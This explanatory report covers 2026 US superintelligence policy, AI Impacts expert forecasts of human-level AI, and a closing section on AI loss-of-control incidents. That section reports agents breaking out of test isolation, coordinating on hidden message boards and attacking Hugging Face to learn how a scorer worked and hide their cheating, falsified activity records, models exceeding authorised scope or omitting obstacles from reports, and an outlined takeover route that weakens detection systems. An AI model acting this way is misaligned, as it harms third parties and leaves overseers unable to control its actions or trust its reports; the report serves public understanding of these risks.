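The second Trump administration at first worked to remove AI rules rather than prepare. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, lists among the administration's achievements the removal of President Biden's AI policies and a July 2025 plan to remove onerous regulations. In the executive order that the fact sheet describes, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump again refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but added that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations" that agencies had to deal with together.

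Three more steps followed within about ten days that autumn. The first was an agreement with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026). The Chinese government also welcomed the dialogue, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

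The second step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six executives as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

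Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keeps the models out of systems they were not meant to enter. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that these controls work. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so one company's clean audit might mean much less than another's. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

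The third step came on 4 October, when Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. They will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

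The dialogue with China moved furthest in the following weeks. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the dialogue's aims, summarised in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two countries would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But neither government put this into a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that a commander switched the system on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits,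 commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

None of this persuaded Trump to slow AI down. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. At the Shenzhen summit he also said, "we have to watch it". In September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already argued at the United Nations Security Council against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. In Congress, the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

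### New policy and new names

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. For now, the order gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A bank's loan-scoring program meets this definition. Unlike Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, it does not require a system to exceed people at anything.

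The White House justified the change by saying that the new name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology, according to a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times saw the change as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when many Americans blamed it for high electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

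Several later announcements changed little besides terminology. On 13 November the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with a new logo and web address. Its programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), and the Marine Corps told its personnel that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use had not changed. The Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force does coordinate investigations and prosecutions, but its targets are foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Under Brundage's definitions, AI fraud is a short-term issue.

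In 2016 the government used the word "super-intelligent" for the one problem it was setting aside. It now uses the word for everything from fraud to warfare, so readers can no longer tell from it whether a policy concerns present systems or far more capable ones. If Congress passed Ansari's ban using the order's definition, the ban would outlaw the loan-scoring program as well as the machine she is worried about. Nobody is proposing that, but the definition could still affect the law. Kratsios had until 28 November to send the president a proposed legal definition of "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order does not specify whether he must make it public. Only Congress can put the definition into law, which could bring some products under existing AI laws or take others out.

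The accord, the dialogue and the Force are a real but modest change in policy. In 2016 the government planned to watch for milestones and pay for research. By late 2026, company leaders had publicly accepted outside audits and a responsibility to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, and the United States was discussing an incident channel with its main rival. The June order still used the old vocabulary, which suggests that the concern about security came before the new name. But the accord is not legally binding on any company, the agreement on military decisions is unwritten, and the Force's main task so far is to write a report.

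The reason for restraint has changed more than the amount of regulation. In 2016 the government thought it could hold back because superintelligence was far away. In 2026 Trump treats it as close enough to compete over. IANS quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." If he is right, the country might lose ground to China while it prepares, a risk that the council never considered. Suppose this risk adds 9 units to the original cost of 1 in the earlier example. Preparation is then worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 20%. A government could therefore take the danger much more seriously than Obama's did and still decide against strict rules.

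The extra 9 units come from preparing *alone*. If China accepted the same limits and each side could verify the other's compliance, most of those units would disappear and the threshold would fall back towards 2%. The dialogue could therefore change American policy more than its results so far suggest. Audits that do not delay a model lose the United States little ground in the race, which may be why the White House was willing to endorse them.

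## Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive

The Obama administration set superintelligence aside partly because it thought experts expected General AI to be decades away. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers about dates in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the last survey in September 2026. Over the four surveys, the forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2061 to 2042. But when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the latest forecast was 2098. Governments that planned for different dates from the same survey would disagree about what was urgent.

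### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In the summer of 2022, it received 738 replies from authors at two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the October 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, and that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those it reached. The December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and drew 2,052 replies, about 10%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

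These response rates are low, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. In 2023 AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in its invitations and paying $50 for a reply. Most of the groups it compared responded at similar rates. Katja Grace, the lead author, also points out in *FAQ* that a larger rival survey had a response rate of only 4%. The comparison is fair, but the rival survey's worse problem doesn't reduce the possible bias in this one.

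AI Impacts thinks its sample also probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits. These researchers might well have given earlier dates. Portfolio.hu notes that in a separate panel study the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, though company heads also have a commercial interest in predicting rapid progress.

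The surveys ask the central question in two forms. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the question is whether machines could do the work, even if nobody has bought them.

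HLMI is a demanding standard because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a new house, which the 2023 respondents did not expect AI to be able to do for another 17 years. A system could meet a looser definition of AGI, or be dangerous, long before it qualified as HLMI.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, averages everyone's curves year by year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The reported year is therefore not the date a typical researcher gave.

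| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Other accounts give slightly different numbers for the first two surveys, but the differences don't matter. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, a figure Portfolio.hu still uses, then revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. For FAOL in 2016, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give 2138 in the preprint and 2136 in the journal version, published in October 2025.

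The middle estimate for when HLMI will arrive moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It moved by 13 years in the fourteen months to October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by another five years in the next fourteen months. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, then, researchers brought their middle estimate forward but became a little more doubtful about a very early arrival. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already placed the date for even odds between 2040 and 2050, a range that includes the latest estimate of 2042.

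A survey held today might give a date in the 2030s if the recent trend has continued, since the December 2024 answers predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026. But good forecasts should not change in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to revise a forecast next year has reason to revise it now. Two large shifts in a row suggest that researchers had been underestimating progress, but they do not show how much researchers still underestimate it.

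### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years, for example how many years it will be until there is a 50% chance of HLMI. It gives the other half fixed periods and asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 or 40 years. A person with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both kinds of question.

In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for people who had to name a year and 34 years away (2057) for people who had to name a probability. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the whole forecast had moved since 2022. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, asking for the probability within a fixed period also produced later dates. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight to reach the headline date of 2047.

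The wording effect makes the predicted date much less trustworthy than the direction of change. AI Impacts also used both wordings in 2022, so the 2022 estimate of 2060 and the 2023 estimate of 2047 are comparable. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Researchers had become more impressed with AI, but it is unclear whether they expected human-level AI in 2040 or 2057.

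### Why every job should not take longer than every task

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is stranger than the effect of asking for a year rather than a probability, because the two dates seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, reads charts, lifts patients and calms relatives. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier if the last tasks machines became able to do were ones that nobody does for a living.

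"Every task" ought to include deciding which task comes next and noticing when something has gone wrong, because workers do these things too. This counts against the objection that a job is more than a list of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable and say they do not know what causes the gap.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw 2023 answers, which show deep disagreement. Respondents asked for probabilities gave an average chance of 55% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 40 years, but only 25% for full automation of labour (FAOL) within 50 years. The median answer for FAOL within ten years was zero.

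Grace and colleagues list several possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the FAOL question might have allowed for a world war or some other disaster. But the raw averages suggest that this can't explain much. Even if the extra ten years made no difference, respondents would have had to think a disaster that stopped automation completely was about 55% likely to bring 55% down to 25%, and few AI researchers can have thought that.

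The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before asking about all labor, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about a job even harder to automate, will probably give a later date than someone who has read the abstract phrase "every task". The jobs respondents named were most often in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. AI researchers may know best how hard it is to automate jobs like their own, or they may overestimate the difficulty because the jobs are their own.

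This explanation leaves open which date is more accurate. Thinking about particular jobs might correct a careless first answer, in which case 2098 is the better estimate, or it might fix people's attention on what is hard about today's jobs. A small piece of independent evidence comes from another question AI Impacts asked in 2023, about how much of the distance to human-level performance people's own areas had covered since they started working in them. If each area continued at the same speed, the median one would get there in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. However, HLMI and FAOL both require every area to get there, not just the median one, and the calculation ignores any acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen.

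Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", and some may have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field of AGI forecasting, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's definition excludes deployment. If specialists can misread the question this way, some respondents in a hurry probably did too.

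The 56-year gap matters to the distinction between short-term and long-term policy because it bears on Brundage's second caveat, that the worst economic effects might come after the safety problems. It is only weak evidence for that caveat. Reading it as support assumes that experts expect machines that can do everything in the 2040s and mass unemployment half a century later, but both questions are about what machines could do, not how long firms would take to use them. The gap is evidence of delayed adoption only if many respondents disregarded the instructions, and nobody knows how many did. The caveat may still be correct, but the case for it has to come from direct forecasts of economic effects and from the history of how firms adopt new technology.

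Adamczewski instead treats the two questions as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, which puts the 50% date at 2073. Much of the difference from 2047 comes from combining the answers, though he also changes the averaging method. He thinks a single figure would stop people from choosing whichever date suits them. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

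Combining the answers makes sense if everyone was thinking of the same event, but if some of the FAOL respondents were picturing adoption, 2073 is an average of forecasts about two different things. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the answers. His other recommendation, to stop quoting a single year, is easier to accept. On his combined figures, experts see a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

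### Panels, markets and a small poll

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as mapping the full spectrum of views among experts and the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts can serve as a check on those of experts who know AI but may not be good at predicting.

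In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a milestone much closer than HLMI, using a benchmark from METR. METR is a research organisation that rates AI systems by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds that AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

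The experts' answers are not very consistent with each other. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could manage tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. At that pace, doubling about every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, more than two years before 2030. Experts might have expected a slowdown, and the medians of two separate questions need not match exactly, but the difference looks a lot like the one in the AI Impacts surveys, where people asked to name a quantity for a given date and people asked to name a date for a given quantity give different forecasts. The evidence also changed while experts were answering, because METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on 8 May.

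An earlier question by the institute shows how easily wording can change what a number means. In 2025 it described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI would, for example, do years of research in days or weeks. It reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be fast enough for everyone to call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 25%, but only the second expert's answer is a probability of rapid progress. After a critic writing as titotal and others objected, the institute corrected its report, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research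 Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The correction does not affect the question about eight-hour tasks, which asked for a date directly.

Other methods tend to give earlier forecasts than the AI Impacts dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had central estimates in the 2030s by early 2026. So did models that project the growth of computing power and spending on it. These forecasts often use easier milestones than HLMI, which explains some of the difference. The computing models also depend on an assumption about how much computing power human-level AI needs, which nobody can measure in advance.

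Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and 22.3% said AGI already exists, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. These answers are compatible with an HLMI date of 2042 because Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Such a system need not do every task, do any task more cheaply than a person, or do physical work such as wiring a house.

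The poll is too small to rely on heavily. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Their answers also suggest a good deal of guesswork, since 52.4% said that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, and nobody has a reliable way to predict when a breakthrough will happen. Unless some of them also said that AGI already existed, at least 19 people must have thought both that it needed a breakthrough and that it would arrive within five years.

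### How disagreement brings an issue forward

When experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, an early arrival is more likely from an official's point of view than if they all agreed on the same middle date. It would therefore be a mistake for the official to dismiss the forecasts or wait for the experts to agree.

Suppose all experts were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2047. A policy ready in 2036 would then be 11 years early. If instead half of them were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2059, the average date would still be 2047, but an official who could not tell which half was right would have to assume a 50% chance that the same policy would be late.

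Real researchers are nearly as divided as this. In Adamczewski's combined figures, a quarter put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that spread comes from the different wordings, but groups of researchers also differ. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Researchers seem to underestimate how far apart they are, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

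How much weight the early dates get depends on how one combines the answers. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 18%. Someone who trusts the typical researcher will use the median. The mean seems better for an official who can't tell which researchers are right, because it counts the minority in proportion to its size. However, if some of the high numbers come from people who were careless or wanted attention, the mean counts those too.

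Disagreement among experts also raises the chance of a very late arrival, but officials have more reason to plan for an early one, because preparing too late usually does more harm than preparing too early. If safety inspectors are ready in 2036 and HLMI comes in 2080, the government has wasted some salaries and may have written rules for the wrong kind of machine. If HLMI comes in 2033, there are no inspectors to oversee it. This argument is much weaker where acting early would do real damage, for instance by banning useful research.

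### The chance that a ten-year policy is late

Brundage warned that long-term issues might arrive sooner than expected, and the surveys can be used to estimate roughly how likely that is. If a government begins work in 2026 on a policy that takes ten years to put in place, the policy will be too late if HLMI arrives first, so the relevant figure is the probability of HLMI by 2036.

The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it increases by 2 percentage points a year and reaches 28% by 2036. The straight line is a reasonable simplification here, because Adamczewski's table shows AI Impacts' curve reaching 20% in 2031, and a line from that point to 50% in 2047 gives 29% for 2036.

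If we use the 50% date from the December 2024 survey and keep the 10% date at 2027, the probability rises by 40 points in 15 years and reaches 34% by 2036. Moving the 10% date a year in either direction changes the 2036 figure by only about one point. The table shows the same calculation for other lead times and the results using the 2023 forecast for FAOL.

| Lead time from 2026 | Late for HLMI (2023 survey) | Late for HLMI (2024 survey) | Late for FAOL (2023 survey) |
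|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18% | 21% | under 10% |
| 10 years | 28% | 34% | under 10% |
| 15 years | 38% | 47% | 12% |

These figures are a little too high in one respect, because they include the chance that HLMI would arrive by 2027, and by the survey's strict definition it almost certainly had not arrived by late 2026. If it does not arrive by the end of 2027 either, an official should remove those 10 points and rescale the rest. For the ten-year policy, that leaves 18 points out of a possible 90, or 20%, on the 2023 survey and 27% on the 2024 survey. But the calculation treats the arrival of HLMI as the deadline, and many policies would be needed sooner. For example, a rule against AI systems that break into power stations is late once any system can do so, even if HLMI has not arrived.

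The wording of the question also affects these forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the mean answers of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed periods imply about a 23% chance of human-level AI by 2036, while the median answers of those who gave years imply about 31%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much larger difference, because the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) does not reach 10% until 2037. An official who believed the FAOL forecast would see little danger of being late with a ten-year policy.

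Whether that official should still start now depends on the costs and losses discussed with the 2016 report, which a survey of dates cannot measure.

The calculation does show that a government cannot decide when to start work on an issue from its arrival year alone. A reporting rule that a ministry can issue in a year and a treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate and verify may both be for HLMI, and so both be "long-term". But if work on both starts in 2026, only the treaty has a 38% to 47% chance of being late. The ministry can delay the reporting rule for a while, provided somebody is watching for when it will be needed.

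## Loss of control over AI systems

In the 2017 guide, Brundage imagined an AI system that breaks the law in pursuit of its goal of making money, which its developers might not have foreseen during development and testing. He used the example to show why systems that can do many kinds of things are hard to deploy safely. He also described a much worse case, in which a powerful system pursues a badly specified goal and causes a global catastrophe. He classed AI safety risks of this sort as long-term. In 2026, systems built by OpenAI and Anthropic did something very similar to the milder case.

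### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave each exercise to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' main message board in less than a week.

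*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by three outside investigators, including Ajeya Cotra. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the break-in went.

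IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and exposed some private data. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or how products worked. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed nothing unusual until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in.

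Most of the hundreds of agents that attacked a real company did so to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. They mistakenly expected it to fail any agent that had plainly cheated. Cotra had assumed that the agents were stealing answers to the exercises, but Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they had worked out a general way to get the answers within four hours.

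This is close to Brundage's example, since OpenAI gave the agents a legitimate task and they used means that nobody had authorised. The main difference is timing. Brundage worried about a system that behaves well in testing and breaks the law later, and he asked whether the parties developing AI should agree in advance on what counts as a risky "deployment". The main model in the July attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never released, so a rule that applied only from deployment would have come too late.

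### Other incidents and how to count them

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from tests in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet. Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the business's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after it had tried and failed to abort. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

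In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI tended to use social engineering (manipulating people instead of software) to achieve their goals. Hindustan Times reports 19 recorded actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts also depend on how many times the institute tested each model, so they alone do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaves more often.

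Outsiders found some incidents before the companies announced them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI admitted that it had not told the public. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), the company then set up a disclosure framework and used it to report six more incidents.

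Incident totals vary widely because people count different things. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, 25 of which also involved some deception. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* says that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, though many may turn out to be trivial.

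The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people using agents or reporting what agents do could explain the rise, even if each agent behaved as before.

In the strict sense, loss of control means that a system acts outside what people authorised and that they cannot readily stop or correct it. Many of these incidents do not meet both conditions. In November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was nothing to stop. The Hugging Face attack comes much closer. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down if it had known about them, but they had been using unsanctioned message boards since May. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same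 as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and the events of July seem to support this.

### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, when the company also moved resources to safety. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access in an environment that should have had none and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (ANI), and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

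OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

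Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the report, OpenAI rates the new model about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is similar to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market.

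### Has the long-term issue come early?

Some people conclude from this that a long-term problem has arrived early. Others see ordinary failures of security and testing. A third group thinks a mild form of the problem is here, but that the catastrophic form would require abilities no system has shown.

Stuart Russell said at a Hindustan Times conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. This is consistent with his answer in the 2016 survey that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligent. OpenAI has conceded part of Russell's point. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment (AI behaving in ways its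 developers did not intend) largely as a research question, but that this year misalignment had begun to have new kinds of real-world impact.

Brundage's definition partly supports this reading. No system of 2017 could have organised the July attack, so loss of control does arise "to a much greater extent" with more advanced AI. But that condition is very easy to meet when the issue barely existed before. He also expected long-term issues to have very long-lasting consequences, and nobody has shown that the 2026 incidents did. Hugging Face is still operating, and OpenAI resumed training after 11 days. The guide's money-making example has more or less come true, but the global catastrophe it mentions alongside has not.

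### The case for ordinary failures

The simplest explanation of the incidents is that companies were careless. In August, a coalition of 15 states blamed OpenAI for testing an experimental model without reasonable controls or oversight (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the models' actions a by-product of trying to solve the exercises. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on machines connected to nothing else.

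This explanation works well for some of Anthropic's incidents. A human security tester with the wrong address could also have attacked the wrong company, as Opus 4.7 did. The explanation works less well for the Hugging Face incident. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out of the test, but not why hundreds of them then attacked a company unconnected to it. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn more about the scorer, which is hard to describe as a by-product of trying to pass. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authority would have been a fault in the product even on a perfectly secure network.

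The evidence from after the attack is mixed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI cut down its models' outside connections, then set other agents to look for weaknesses in those that remained. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service. Security teams don't usually have to contain software that can look for weaknesses itself, and each new model is likely to be better at finding them. But OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. If so, ordinary security work had some effect. However, this was OpenAI's assessment of its own defences, and NDTV reports that METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities.

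Loss of control would satisfy the "much greater extent" clause even if every incident began with a human mistake. A 2017 chess program accidentally connected to the internet would have kept playing chess, but the same mistake with a 2026 model can lead to a break-in at another company. With a more capable model, it could presumably do more harm. In 2016, Stephen Smith likened losing control of AI to losing control of any other autonomous system. He may have been right about the remedies, but the harm from a single mistake grows with the model's ability.

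### The case for a mild form

Cotra calls the attack a "major warning shot" and thinks it went more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the route she describes, agents first set up a hidden, unauthorized operation that keeps running inside an AI company. They bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the hidden group gains control of the company and its next models, and eventually of governments and armed forces that depend on those models.

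"More than halfway" is a judgement about the agents' behaviour, mainly how many cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they tried to hide. The hardest steps may still be ahead. Cotra says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and Greenblatt found that they seldom seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to deceiving the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false records of what an agent had done, but those the investigators saw were small, obvious trials. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering the original logs, though they could not rule it out after 13 July.

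Cotra expects leading agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden operation, by about late February 2027, six months after her essay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Both know the technology well, but these are personal forecasts. Readers can't check them against the AI Impacts surveys, which cover human-level AI, because neither forecast requires AI to reach that level.

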